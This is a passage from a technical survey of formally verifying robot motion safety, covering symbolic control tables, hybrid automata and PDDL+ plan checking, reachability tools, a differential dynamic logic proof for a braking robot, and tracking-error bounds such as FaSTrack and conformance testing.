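With cells 0.25 m wide, "forward" from cell k leads to k + 1, k + 2 or k + 3, so the robot always makes progress, and the backward search reaches every cell in the aisle. Halving the cell width in this one dimension doubles the total number of cells, and halving it in six dimensions multiplies the total by 64.

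A loose estimate of the successors can do the same harm as large cells. For the vehicle in the maze, Reissig and colleagues tried a version of β that used the largest L for all commands instead of a separate one for each. The model grew by only 16%, to 43 million transitions, but it no longer had a policy that completed the patrol. So when a program finds no policy, the cause may be the machine, the cells or the estimate of the successors. The failure is safe because the robot gets no policy, but an engineer can't tell from it which of the three to change.

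Meyer, Girard and Witrant (2017), in *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models*, reduce the number of cells by splitting the system into parts. Each part has its own controller and its own finite model, which also includes a few variables that other parts control. If an engineer splits six dimensions into three parts, and each model has two variables of its own and one from another part, the three models together have 24 million cells instead of 6.4 × 10¹³. Each controller has to be safe for every permitted value of the variables missing from its model, assuming the other controllers keep those variables within their safe ranges. Allowing for all those values adds spurious transitions, but including variables from other parts removes some of them. The method suits systems whose parts affect each other weakly. It helps less with a robot's speed and its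 distance to an obstacle, because a controller needs both to brake in time.

### Between two time steps

The argument so far covers only the machine's state at each time step. Between steps, the machine could leave the safe region and come back, as in the diagonal drive past the rack. During a step of length τ, a robot with top speed v is always within vτ/2 of its position at the start or end of the step, whichever is nearer. At 2 m/s with steps of 0.1 s, this distance is 0.1 m. Engineers can therefore enlarge every forbidden region by 0.1 m and check the robot's position only at the time steps.

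Reissig and colleagues' framework allows for such a margin, but their two examples do not use it because both state the constraint only at the time steps. The vehicle example has steps of 0.3 s, so the proof does not rule out the vehicle clipping the corner of a wall between steps. Anyone judging such a guarantee should check whether it includes this margin.

### A seven-joint robot arm

An arm with seven joints has fourteen dimensions, a position and a speed for each joint, and 200 cells per dimension would give about 1.6 × 10³² cells. *CSymPlan*, a paper from August 2026, avoids this by modelling only the tool at the end of the arm. The policy chooses an acceleration for the tool, and a torque controller beneath it uses the arm's equations of motion to compute joint torques that should produce this acceleration. If they do, the tool moves like a free point:

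ẋ = v, v̇ = u + disturbance

where x is the tool's position, v its velocity and u the acceleration that the policy has chosen. In three-dimensional space this model has six dimensions, three for position and three for velocity. Six is still too many for fine cells, but at 20 cells per dimension it would come to 64 million, which a computer can handle.

The certificate guarantees that, from any starting cell for which the search succeeded, the arm's tool reaches the goal region and almost stops there, without entering an obstacle or the safety margin around it. It does not cover the elbow and other links, joint limits, or collisions of the arm with itself. An arm reaching over a box could therefore still hit it with the forearm, even if the tool stays well clear.

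The certificate also depends on the torque controller. The difference between the tool's requested and actual acceleration must stay within the disturbance bound, which the researchers set from errors recorded while the arm made representative motions. In the aisle example, and in those of Reissig and colleagues, the machine receives the table's command directly, without a lower controller. *CSymPlan* uses a lower controller to reduce the model from fourteen dimensions to six, so the proof has to assume that this controller is accurate enough. The paper states this assumption explicitly and treats its hardware trials as evidence that the bound is large enough.

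The first of the system's two versions computes a policy in advance for fixed obstacles and a fixed goal. In the reported simulation, this took 290 seconds, compared with an average of 6.2 seconds for an ordinary path planner, but each decision afterwards took about 0.05 milliseconds. The system completed every simulated task with no recorded safety violations, while the path planner combined with a tracking controller completed 76% and violated a safety limit in 10%. The comparison counted a violation only when the tool left its safe region or the arm exceeded a speed or torque limit, so it would not have counted a collision of the forearm alone.

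The second version handles obstacles that move. The cells and transitions depend only on how the tool moves, so the program builds them once. When a camera detects a new obstacle, the program updates which cells are forbidden and repeats only the backward search from the goal. The table gives results as percentages of trials (150 for *CSymPlan*) from simulations with a shelf, a maze and a moving obstacle.

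| Method | Reached the goal | Broke a safety limit | Stopped or ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified symbolic policy | 94 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Repeated optimisation over a short horizon | 91 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| Repeated sampling of random command sequences | 88 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| Path planner with a tracking controller | 74 | 9.3 | 16.7 |
| Simple controller with a safety filter | 83 | 1.3 | 15.7 |
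| Neural network trained to imitate a planner | 86 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

The symbolic policy does best in both of the first two columns, though not always by much. The safety filter's 1.3% would be two trials in 150, too few to show a real difference from zero. The filter was weak at reaching the goal. It corrects one command at a time without searching for a route, so it can get stuck in a maze.

On a real Franka FR3 arm, the second version reached the goal in 27 of 30 trials, stopped safely in the other three and never broke a safety limit. Thirty trials without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 10%, so they are weak evidence compared with a proof whose assumptions hold. The measurements also show how much safety depends on those assumptions. In a maze with moving walls, the largest tracking error was 6.0 cm, and the tool's closest approach to a wall averaged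 3.5 cm per trial. The same policy might have hit a wall if the disturbance bound or the margin had been a few centimetres too small.

Obstacles can also move while the robot is planning. On average, the obstacle map was 78 milliseconds old when a search began, and the search took another 153 milliseconds. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s covers about 12 cm in that time. The certificate does not apply if an obstacle moves into the planned path before the next search has finished. A robot that stops because it has no certified command can still be hit. The guarantee for moving obstacles therefore needs a bound on their speed and a margin large enough for it.

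### Training networks inside the cells

A table of commands allows only a handful of commands, which can make the motion jerky, and it requires a new search when the task changes. A certified table can serve as the backup for a learned controller, but a network can also work inside the finite model. The network can give different commands within the same cell and still meet the condition on successors, as long as the model lists the outcomes of every command it might give there.

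Suppose a network chooses the robot's movement in cell 18 of the aisle and can only output values between −0.5 and 0. Wherever the robot is in that cell, and whichever value the network picks, it ends up between 8.4 and 9.6 m, in one of the cells 16 to 19. All of these are safe, and the proof uses only the limits on the network's output, so the designer can train the network for smooth or economical driving without verifying what it has learned.

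Sun and Shoukry (2022), in *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, build a planner for wheeled robots on this idea. Their neural networks use rectified linear units, so each network is made up of linear pieces. For a given cell, they choose a permitted range for the coefficients of these pieces. Training alternates between gradient descent, which improves the network's performance, and a correction, which changes the last layer's weights as little as possible to bring every linear piece that touches the cell back into the permitted range. The correction is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, but finding all the linear pieces can take much longer in a large network.

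The result is a library of small networks, trained before anyone knows the map or the task. Given a task as a temporal logic formula, the program builds a finite model in which each transition corresponds to one of the networks, then searches it to choose which network controls the robot in each cell. Because the program searches the model, the robot can handle a formula that was not used in training. The model also tracks how much of the formula the robot has satisfied, which a network whose only input is the current position cannot do.

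The guarantee is weaker than the one for the aisle. Sun and Shoukry use a Markov decision process, a finite model in which each choice leads to several next states with known probabilities, and aim for a policy that satisfies the formula with at least a stated probability. The probabilities come partly from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates from data how far the real robot departs from the simulator and how uncertain that estimate is. In *Specification-guided safe learning for robotic systems*, Jiang, Zhao and Coogan (2025) also combine a Markov decision process with a Gaussian process, and they let the robot keep collecting data, moving only where it is safe, until the probability of completing the task is high enough. In both cases, a robot on a kind of floor where nobody has collected data may be much less likely to succeed than the model predicts.

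## Checking plans that mix continuous change with switches of mode

A finite model replaces continuous motion with a list of cells. A checker can instead keep the differential equations and follow the machine through every step of the plan and every switch of mode. This needs no grid and can cover every moment of a run. But no program can settle every question of this kind, so it matters which method produced an answer.

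### The robot as a hybrid automaton

A hybrid automaton is a graph whose nodes are modes. Each mode has a flow, which is a set of differential equations for the continuous variables, and a domain, which is a condition that must hold while the system is in that mode. Each edge is a possible switch between modes. It has a guard, which is the condition under which the system can take the edge, and a reset, which sets the variables' values after the switch.

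For the warehouse robot, let p be its position, v its speed and m the position of the line. The robot accelerates at 1 m/s² and brakes at 2 m/s².

| Mode | Flow | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| drive | ṗ = v, v̇ = 1 | to brake, on command |
| brake | ṗ = v, v̇ = −2 | to stopped, when v = 0; to drive, on command |
| stopped | ṗ = 0, v̇ = 0 | to drive, on command |

The domain of "brake" is v ≥ 0. Without this constraint and the "stopped" mode, the equations would describe a robot that brakes to a standstill and then accelerates backwards. The resets do not change p or v, because a robot's position and velocity cannot change instantly. A clock measuring the time since the last command would reset to zero at each command.

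### Planning when the world also acts

In ordinary PDDL, nothing changes unless the planner acts. PDDL+ adds processes, which change numbers continuously while a condition holds, and events, which happen as soon as their condition becomes true. Fox and Long (2006), in *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning*, define the language by translating each planning problem into a hybrid automaton. The division of labour has stayed the same since: in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), too, the planner chooses the actions and the environment triggers the events. For the robot, one process and one event could read:

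```
(:process moving
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (not (stopped))
  :effect (and (increase (p) (* #t (v)))
               (increase (v) (* #t (a)))))

(:event standstill
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (braking) (<= (v) 0))
  :effect (and (not (braking)) (stopped)
               (assign (a) 0)))
```

The symbol `#t` marks a rate, so p grows at rate v and v at rate a. If several processes affect the same number, their rates add up.

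A PDDL+ plan lists only the planner's actions and their times, so the checker has to work out what else happens. It runs the active processes until the next planned action or the first event, whichever comes sooner, applies that action or event, works out which processes are now active, and repeats. Suppose the robot stands 3.2 m from the line and the plan is to drive at 1 s and brake at 3 s. The robot reaches 2 m/s after 2 m, brakes over another metre, and triggers the `standstill` event at 4 s, 0.2 m short of the line. The plan does not list that event, and the robot travels the last metre after the plan's final action.

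The plan is valid if the checker can fill in the missing events and periods of continuous change so that the automaton accepts the whole run. An event must happen as soon as its condition holds, even if delaying it would make the plan work. Fox and Long enforce this with an extra clock that starts when the condition becomes true and must read zero in every mode, so no time can pass until the event has happened.

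The main example is a simplified model of Beagle 2, a Mars lander with solar panels and a battery whose charge must never fall below a safety threshold. In one plan, the battery starts at 45% and drains while the instruments draw more power than the panels supply. The charge reaches its lowest point, about 20%, at 2.95 hours after dawn, when supply catches up with demand. No action starts or ends at that moment, so a checker that tested the charge only at the start and end of each action would find plenty of charge and miss the low point.

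### Questions that no checker can always answer

Fox and Long prove that no program can validate every PDDL+ plan. They take a register machine, a very simple computer that adds to and subtracts from a few counters, and turn each of its instructions into an event. The event for instruction 5, for example, has the precondition that instruction 5 is next, and its effect is to change a counter and make another instruction next. A single action starts the machine, and the goal is for the machine to halt. The plan with only that action is valid if and only if the machine's program eventually halts. A validator for all PDDL+ plans could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do.

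The argument works because the plan leaves out the events. In PDDL2.1, an earlier version of the language, a plan lists every change of state, so a checker can replay it. The argument also depends on long chains of events, each setting off the next. Fox and Long note that a checker can simulate the processes and events efficiently if the modeller forbids such chains and describes continuous change with polynomials and some exponential functions.

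Checking one plan is only part of the problem. To show that a machine is safe whatever the planner does, someone has to show that no run of the automaton reaches an unsafe state. This is the reachability problem, and it is undecidable for hybrid automata in general. It is decidable for some restricted classes:

- In a timed automaton, every variable is a clock that runs at rate 1, and switches can set it back to zero. The clock values fall into finitely many regions that behave alike, so a program can search them all.
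- In an initialised rectangular automaton, each variable's rate lies in a fixed interval, and a switch that changes the rate must also reset the variable. If modellers drop the reset requirement, the problem becomes undecidable again.

The reset requirement excludes most physical machines. In an example from Fox and Long, someone opens a second tap while a tank is filling. The fill rate changes, so the model would have to reset the water level. The warehouse robot fits neither class. When it starts to brake, its speed keeps its value but begins to change at a new rate, and its position changes at a rate that is not constant even within a mode.

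"Undecidable" means that no single program gives a correct yes or no for every automaton in the class. A proof may still exist for a particular automaton, and the robot has a short one, given below. In practice, a tool may therefore run forever, return "unknown", or answer a narrower question. If it fails to reach an answer for a robot, that is not evidence that the robot is safe or unsafe.

Chen, Williams and Fan (2021), in *Optimal Mixed Discrete-Continuous Planning for Linear Hybrid Systems*, narrow the question by fixing the number of actions. If the conditions are linear, finding a plan then becomes an optimisation problem that standard software can solve. A planner that finds no plan within the limit can raise it and try again. The limit is a bigger problem for proving safety, because a machine that cannot break a constraint in 20 steps may still do so in the 21st.

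### Violations between time steps

Many checkers simulate the motion and test the constraint at regular intervals. Suppose a strip of wet paint 0.15 m wide crosses the aisle, from 4.02 to 4.17 m, and the robot must not touch it. At 2 m/s, checks every 0.1 s are 0.2 m apart. If the robot is at 4.00 m at one check and 4.20 m at the next, the checker reports no violation, although the robot has driven through the paint. The checker would miss the strip in a quarter of all possible alignments between the strip and the checks.

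Checking every 0.05 s would always detect a crossing of this strip, but no interval is short enough for every case, because a robot that cuts a corner can be inside a forbidden region for an arbitrarily short time. The margin from the previous section does work. If the checker widens the strip by 0.1 m on each side, to 0.35 m in total, the robot cannot cross it between two checks. This requires a reliable bound on speed, and it forbids some harmless motion.

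#### Event detection

A simulator can test whether a quantity such as p − 4.02 has changed sign between two checks and, if it has, narrow down the moment of the crossing. This detects the robot crossing the edge of the paint, because the robot is before the edge at one check and past it at the next. It can still miss a robot that rolls 1 cm over a line and back between two checks, because the sign is the same at both.

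*Numerical Integration and Dynamic Discretization in Heuristic Search Planning over Hybrid Domains* (Ramirez, Scala and colleagues, 2017) presents FS+, a planner that detects events while searching for a plan. FS+ advances time in long planning steps, simulates each one in much shorter steps, and ends a planning step early when a condition stops holding. In one example, a boat has to reach a goal area through variable winds. With planning steps of up to 100 s, FS+ took 0.32 s to find a plan that covers 2,430 s of sailing. But the simulation uses ordinary numerical integration, which solves the equations approximately, without a proved bound on the error.

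#### Interval reachability

A reachability tool computes with sets instead of single positions. The reachable set is all the states the system can reach from the permitted starts under the permitted disturbances. Tools can rarely compute it exactly, so they compute an over-approximation, a set that contains it and may be larger. If the robot starts a step between 3.98 and 4.00 m and holds a speed between 1.9 and 2.0 m/s, then throughout the next 0.1 s it is somewhere between 3.98 and 4.20 m. This interval overlaps the paint, so the tool cannot prove the step safe.

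Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how one such tool, JuliaReach, obtains a rigorous bound for nonlinear equations. It first computes an approximate solution as a polynomial in time, then puts an error band around the polynomial and tests whether the equations map the band into itself. If they do, the true solution lies in the band for the whole time step. If not, the tool widens the band or shortens the step and tries again. It also accounts for rounding errors.

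If the over-approximated set does not touch the forbidden region, the model is safe for the period the tool has covered. If it does, the model may actually be unsafe, or the set may have grown too large. Switches make this problem worse because one part of the set may reach a guard well before another, and the tool has to follow both.

Covering the time between steps can add a lot of computing time. The competition's report on linear systems, also titled *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026), includes a vibrating beam with 2,000 variables and a load that changes unpredictably. JuliaReach needed 6.5 s when it considered only the time steps and 869 s when it also covered the time between them. CORA, a rival tool, took 68 s to cover all the time.

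#### Solvers with a numerical tolerance

Another approach is to write the whole question as equations and inequalities and use a solver to check whether they have a solution. Solvers can't guarantee an exact answer when the problem includes sines, exponentials and differential equations, so solvers such as dReal use a tolerance δ that the user chooses. They return either that there is no solution or that there is one if each condition may be off by up to δ.

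How much the answer guarantees depends on the question. If an engineer asks whether the robot can cross the line within ten steps, "no solution" proves that it cannot, while an approximate solution may be a false alarm. If the task is to find a sequence of actions that keeps the robot behind the line, only an approximate solution is useful, and the resulting plan may break the constraint slightly. A safety margin helps, but it must be larger than the errors that can build up over several steps.

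### A proof for the braking robot

Theorem proving avoids time steps. The proof below uses differential dynamic logic, the source of the form φ → [α]ψ in the first section. A run of the program α may stop at any moment during the motion, so a proof that ψ holds after every run also shows that ψ holds throughout the motion.

The proof needs a condition that is true at the start, stays true whatever the controller does, and implies that the robot is behind the line. Stopping from speed v with braking rate b takes v²/(2b) metres, and this distance must fit into the remaining m − p. Multiplying by 2b gives

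v² ≤ 2b(m − p)

This condition implies safety. Its left side is never negative, so m − p cannot be negative either, which means the robot has not passed the line.

To see that full braking preserves the condition, take the difference between its two sides, e = 2b(m − p) − v². While the robot brakes, ṗ = v and v̇ = −b, so

ė = −2bv − 2v(−b) = 0

The difference stays constant, so if it was at least zero when braking began, it remains so. If the brakes are stronger, with some rate B > b, the difference changes at the rate ė = 2v(B − b), which is never negative. The proof therefore needs only a lower bound on braking. It doesn't require solving the differential equations, which is a great advantage when they have no closed-form solution.

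Acceleration uses up the difference, so the controller may choose it only if enough will remain at the next command, at most ε seconds later. After accelerating at rate A for a time t, the robot has speed v + At and has moved vt + At²/2. The condition at that moment is

(v + At)² ≤ 2b(m − p − vt − At²/2)

Collecting terms gives

2b(m − p) ≥ v² + (A + b)(At² + 2vt)

The right side grows with t, so the worst case is t = ε. Condition C is the inequality with t = ε. Dividing it by 2b gives the rule from the first section without the allowance for position error. With A = 1, b = 2 and ε = 0.1, a robot at 2 m/s may accelerate only if it has at least 1.31 m left. It needs 1.20 m to hold its speed (setting A = 0) and 1.00 m to brake in time. From a standstill, it may accelerate if it has at least 7.5 mm left, because it can gain little speed in a tenth of a second.

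The complete statement, for A ≥ 0, b > 0 and ε > 0, is

v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2b(m − p) → [(choose; c := 0; move)*] p ≤ m

where

choose = (?C; a := A) ∪ (a := −b) ∪ (?v = 0; a := 0)

move = {p′ = v, v′ = a, c′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ c ≤ ε}

The sign ∪ marks a free choice, a question mark marks a test that must succeed, and the star repeats the loop any number of times. The clock c forces a new command after at most ε seconds. Braking needs no test, so the controller always has a safe option. The statement does not depend on how the controller chooses between the permitted commands, so the same proof can apply to a planner, a human driver or a neural network.

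Platzer points out that engineers don't need to know the condition C in advance. If they leave out the test, the proof gets stuck on the acceleration branch, and the inequality left to prove is the missing condition. He considers such conditions the most valuable product of a proof, apart from the proof itself. They can also serve as run-time checks on an unverified controller.

### What KeYmaera X checks and what a person supplies

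KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic. A person writes the model, the starting condition and the safety condition. For a loop, the prover also needs an invariant, here v² ≤ 2b(m − p) together with v ≥ 0. The prover can sometimes find the invariant itself, but often a person has to provide it. The proof then has three parts, which show that the invariant holds at the start, that it implies safety, and that each pass through the loop preserves it. The last part has one branch for each command.

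KeYmaera X checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms of the logic. According to Platzer, the code that a proof's correctness depends on has fewer than 2,000 lines, and researchers have used two other provers to confirm that the logic is sound. The arithmetic is a weaker point because, as Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on theorem proving, the prover passes inequalities to external programs such as Z3 and Mathematica and accepts their answers without checking them. A verified replacement for these programs is still under development.

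The same report gives the number of problems that KeYmaera X proved on its own and with a script that guided the proof:

| Problems | Total | Automatic | With a script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small hybrid systems | 61 | 50 | 60 |
| Nonlinear equations without switches | 141 | 85 | 101 |
| Games against an opponent | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Larger case studies | 8 | 5 | 8 |

The case studies concern trains, aircraft and robots that must avoid collisions. With scripts, the proofs took 9.2 s on average and 31.2 s at most, not counting the time spent writing the scripts. The one small system without a proof required showing that something eventually happens, rather than that something never happens.

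Software changes can also break a prover. While the developers were moving KeYmaera X to a new version of its programming language, they introduced a bug that affected a driving problem. The prover completed a proof, but a final comparison found that the proved statement differed from the original one, so Geretti and colleagues list no result for that problem. The comparison is an important safeguard because a correct proof of a different statement doesn't establish the one the engineer needs.

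### Switches that take no time, and guards that depend on sensors

A model can switch modes infinitely often without time advancing. Suppose an engineer lets the robot drive when it has at least 1.4 m left and brake when it has at most 1.4 m left. At exactly 1.4 m both conditions hold, so the model can switch back and forth endlessly at that instant. In other models the switches come closer and closer together, like the bounces of a ball, so that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Control theorists call both kinds of run Zeno. Ramirez and colleagues note that their planning language allows Zeno runs if the modeller sets the minimum duration of a step to zero.

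Such runs can make a safety proof empty. If the model above lacked the choice "?v = 0; a := 0", a robot standing just short of the line could not accelerate, because C is false there. It could only brake, but braking at a standstill would make its speed negative, which the domain forbids. Time in the model would therefore stop. If the model also contained a forklift driving towards the robot, the forklift would never arrive, and the prover could establish that the two never collide. Anyone judging such a proof should check that time can continue from every state the model can reach. A minimum time between switches prevents endless switching, and it is realistic for a controller that issues a command only every 0.1 s.

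Sensors cause a different problem because the robot checks the guard against a measured distance, which may be off by 0.05 m. If the controller allows acceleration at a measured 1.31 m, the true distance may be only 1.26 m, and the proof no longer applies. The model has to let the robot switch modes anywhere within the error band, and the controller has to add the error to its threshold, as the rule in the first section does. If the true speed may also be 0.1 m/s higher than the measured speed, the robot needs another 0.12 m.

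Near the threshold, noise can also make the controller alternate between driving and braking at every command. The proof still holds, since every command passes its test, but the switching strains the brakes and the load. Engineers usually set two thresholds, so that once the robot starts braking, it needs noticeably more room before it may accelerate again.

### What current tools can handle

Reachability tools now handle large linear systems that have no switches. In the 2026 competition, CORA solved a randomly generated problem with 5,000 variables, which its developers had not seen, in 27 seconds. It also solved a model of heat flow with 125,000 variables in about 20 minutes, though neither entrant solved the version with a million. The hybrid problems in the set are much smaller because switches are hard to handle. They are a powertrain with up to 51 continuous variables, a brake that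 switches 1,001 times at fixed times, and a spacecraft with three modes that may have to abort its approach at any moment within four hours.

Nonlinear problems are smaller still. In one, a car and its controller, with ten variables between them, follow a planned path through traffic. The tools must show that the car hits nothing and stays within its steering and acceleration limits. JuliaReach verified this in 32 s, CORA in 152 s and a third tool, DynIbex, in 573 s. The times are not quite comparable, because JuliaReach's result covers only disturbances that are unknown but constant, whereas the problem lets them change at any time. All three results also assume that the car's position is measured to within 2 mm in each direction, a far tighter bound than the warehouse robot's 5 cm.

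A symbolic proof works better than reachability analysis for a chemical reaction in the same set, in which three substances turn into one another. The tools must bound the sum of the three concentrations after 40 s. The reachability tools took between 25 s and almost two hours, depending on the tool and the reaction rates. KeYmaera X needed 0.2 s for a single proof that covers all the reaction rates, because the changes in the three concentrations cancel out and their sum stays constant. The braking proof relies on the same kind of cancellation. The prover is much less effective when nobody can find a quantity like this sum.

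In *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, Holzinger and Ladner (2026) judged the results of CORA, JuliaReach, DynIbex and four other tools repeatable. No tool took part in their evaluation for systems with piecewise constant rates, the class closest to the decidable classes.

Chen and colleagues tested their hybrid planner on problems involving a Mars rover that gives an astronaut a lift, mid-air refuelling, and deliveries by truck and drone. The planner found good plans for every problem within seconds and proved most of them optimal, while Scotty, a leading planner at the time, failed to solve half of the problems within ten minutes. The optimality proofs concern the length of the plan in a linear model without disturbances.

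PDDL+ planners mostly return plans that have passed a numerical simulation but have no sound guarantee. The validator VAL simulates the processes and events, and FS+ does the same during its search. Chen and colleagues describe SMTPlan+ and a planner based on dReal as complete for a fixed number of time steps, meaning they find a plan of that length if one exists. Even so, a plan from dReal satisfies its conditions only up to the tolerance. Other researchers translate PDDL+ problems into hybrid automata and give them to verification tools, but mainly to prove that no plan exists.

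Even an exact check of a PDDL+ plan would cover very little, because the language describes a single starting state and no disturbances. The plan to drive at 1 s and brake at 3 s is valid with 0.2 m to spare, but it takes the robot 0.05 m over the line if the robot starts 0.25 m further forward. Fox and Long suggest looking for plans surrounded by a "fuzzy tube" of similar runs that are all valid. An engineer can get closer to this today by giving a reachability tool the finished plan, a set of starting states and a bound for each disturbance.

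## Bounding the difference between the model and the machine

The braking proof assumes that the robot can always decelerate at b or more, and the value of b has to come from the real world. Suppose the robot drives at 2 m/s and starts to brake exactly 1 m before the line. With b = 2 m/s², it needs 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 m and stops at the line. On a wet floor it brakes at only 1 m/s² and needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m, so it crosses the line at about 1.4 m/s and stops 1 m beyond it. The proof is still valid, but its assumption that the robot can brake at 2 m/s² or more is false on this floor.

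The builder can keep the proof by setting b = 1. At 2 m/s, the rule from the first section then requires 2.46 m of room before the robot may accelerate, up from 1.36 m. This adjustment is easy when only one number is uncertain, but a robot steering between racks or a drone flying in wind can deviate from its plan in several directions at once. Engineers therefore need a more general way to turn an error bound into a safe plan.

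### Enlarging the obstacles

The usual method starts with a tracking error bound, the greatest possible distance between the machine's planned and actual positions. The software enlarges every obstacle by this distance before planning, so a path that avoids the enlarged obstacles keeps the machine clear of the real ones.

Suppose the robot drives between two racks and e is its sideways distance from the planned path. In each time step the controller removes half of the error, and the uneven floor adds up to 0.05 m in either direction:

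e⁺ = 0.5e + w, |w| ≤ 0.05

If the error is at most 0.1 m now, it is at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 m after the next step. A robot that starts within 0.1 m of its path therefore stays within 0.1 m of it. The errors from −0.1 to 0.1 m form an invariant set, a set of states that the controlled system never leaves.

If the racks are 1 m apart and the robot is 0.6 m wide, the robot's centre has to stay 0.3 m from each rack. The error bound adds 0.1 m on each side, which leaves the planner a strip 0.2 m wide. If the floor can push the robot 0.1 m per step, the error bound doubles to 0.2 m and the strip shrinks to a line. With any larger bound the planner must find another route, even though the robot would probably have got through, so a builder who chooses a generous bound for safety loses the use of narrow passages.

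Tube-based predictive control applies the same idea to a controller that plans a short way ahead, executes the first command and plans again. It plans a path z with commands v for a model without disturbances, then sends the machine the command

u = v + K(x − z)

where x is the measured state and K determines how strongly the controller corrects an error. The correction keeps the machine inside a tube around z, and the planner tightens its constraints by the width of the tube. It also has to hold back part of the motors' and brakes' range for the correction. On the wet floor, a plan that already demands 1 m/s² leaves nothing to correct with.

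The width of the tube depends on the disturbance bound, but *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) notes that standard tube methods do not supply this bound for a learned model. *Quantile-Based Command-Reserve MPC for Current-Command Gimbal Pointing* (2026) states that its tube also assumes a complete error model and exact state measurement, and that sensor error would need its own term.

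Success on real hardware doesn't show that anyone has found a valid bound. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) says that one set of real-robot experiments succeeded because the engineers had tuned the distance to obstacles well enough. For an insect-sized flying robot, *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* (2025) estimates the tube by simulating random disturbances, then claims that every permitted disturbance sequence stays inside it. Random samples can miss the worst sequence, so they don't support that claim.

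### FaSTrack: a chase between two models

The formula for the racks works because the error follows a simple linear rule. FaSTrack (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) computes a bound on the error for more complicated machines. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) extend the method and prove that the bound holds. They use a simple planning model for speed and a more detailed tracking model that includes disturbances.

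The computation treats tracking as a pursuit-evasion game. The tracking model is controlled to minimize its distance from the planning model, while the planning model and the disturbances act to maximize that distance. Real planners are not designed to do this, but a bound that holds in the worst case holds for every path they could choose.

Let r be the state of the tracking model relative to the planning model, and let l(r) measure the error, for instance as the squared distance between the two. V(r) is the largest value l will ever reach in a pursuit game that starts at r, if both sides play optimally. V can't rise over time, because it is a maximum over the future, and each moment drops out of that maximum once it has passed. So if the state starts in the set where V is below some level, it stays in that set. The smallest such set gives the tracking error bound, and V also determines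 which command keeps the machine inside it. The machine needs that command only at the edge of the set, and any controller can be used elsewhere.

All of this happens before the robot senses its surroundings. As it moves, the robot detects obstacles, enlarges them by the stored bound and replans. It also shrinks the goal region by the same amount, so that when the planning model reaches the smaller region, the robot is inside the original one.

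In one example, a car model with five variables follows a planning model with three. The bound is 0.065 length units, about the distance the planning model travels in 0.65 s. Computing it took around 23 hours on a grid of 55 million points, and according to the paper, five dimensions is the limit of this method. The bound could be computed for a drone model with ten variables only because the variables split into independent groups of at most four. The drone follows a point that moves at up to 0.5 m/s in each direction, in wind of up to 0.1 m/s, and its bound is about 0.9 m. The planner therefore cannot route the drone through a gap narrower than about 1.8 m, and the drone's own size increases that minimum.

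If the tracking model can't keep up with the planning model, the bound grows with time and the guarantee covers only a limited period.

The FaSTrack proof covers the difference between two models. FaSTrack turns a disturbance bound into a tracking error bound, but the disturbance bound has to come from knowledge of the machine. Chen and colleagues chose the disturbance limits for their examples and tested the method only in simulation, where the wind stayed within those limits. If real gusts reach 0.2 m/s, the tracking error bound of 0.9 m no longer applies.

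### Limits from physics and components

Some limits follow from physics. A robot that brakes through its wheels on a level floor cannot decelerate faster than μg, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and floor and g is 9.8 m/s². Braking at 2 m/s² therefore requires a μ of at least about 0.2, and with a μ of 0.1 the robot can reach only about 1 m/s², however good its brakes are. This formula gives the strongest possible braking, but the proof depends on the weakest braking the robot might have, so the builder still has to decide how slippery the floor may get within the operating conditions.

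Data sheets have a similar gap. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, model a car's disc brake with

torque = piston area × friction radius × μ × pressure

Here μ is the coefficient of friction between pad and disc. The drawings give the area and the radius, and a sensor measures the pressure. The drawings don't give μ, which is the least certain factor because it varies with temperature, wear and dirt.

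A bound derived from physics assumes that each part stays within its rating and that someone has listed every effect that matters. If the list is incomplete, the machine can depart from the model even though every part passes its own inspection.

### Testing the model against recorded runs

Recorded runs can expose effects that nobody listed. Engineers have long fitted models to such data, but usually to minimise the average error. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) explain in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* that a model fitted this way may describe the machine well on average without bounding how far the two can differ.

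Conformance testing checks whether the model's reachable set contains every recorded run. If it doesn't, engineers can add unknown terms to the model's equations, such as an extra force or a sensor error, and compute the ranges for them that keep the reachable sets as small as possible while containing every measurement. Under suitable simplifications, this optimization problem is a linear program.

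What a conforming model is good for depends on what the test compares:

- Reachset conformance requires each output of the machine to lie in the set predicted for that moment. This is enough to transfer a claim such as "the robot never crosses the line".
- Trace conformance requires the model to reproduce whole sequences of outputs, and it also transfers formulas in linear temporal logic. Suppose a model predicts that a robot is on the left at both of two moments or on the right at both. A robot that changes sides passes the reachset test, because each position is possible at each moment, but fails the trace test.
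- Simulation conformance requires the model to reproduce the internal states as well. The feedback refinement relation behind symbolic control belongs to this family, so a reachset test alone does not justify a table of commands for cells.

*Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) extends the first test to hybrid systems, here robots whose dynamics change when they touch something. In *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) fit the model and design the controller together for linear systems.

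#### Eight stops on a brake test bench

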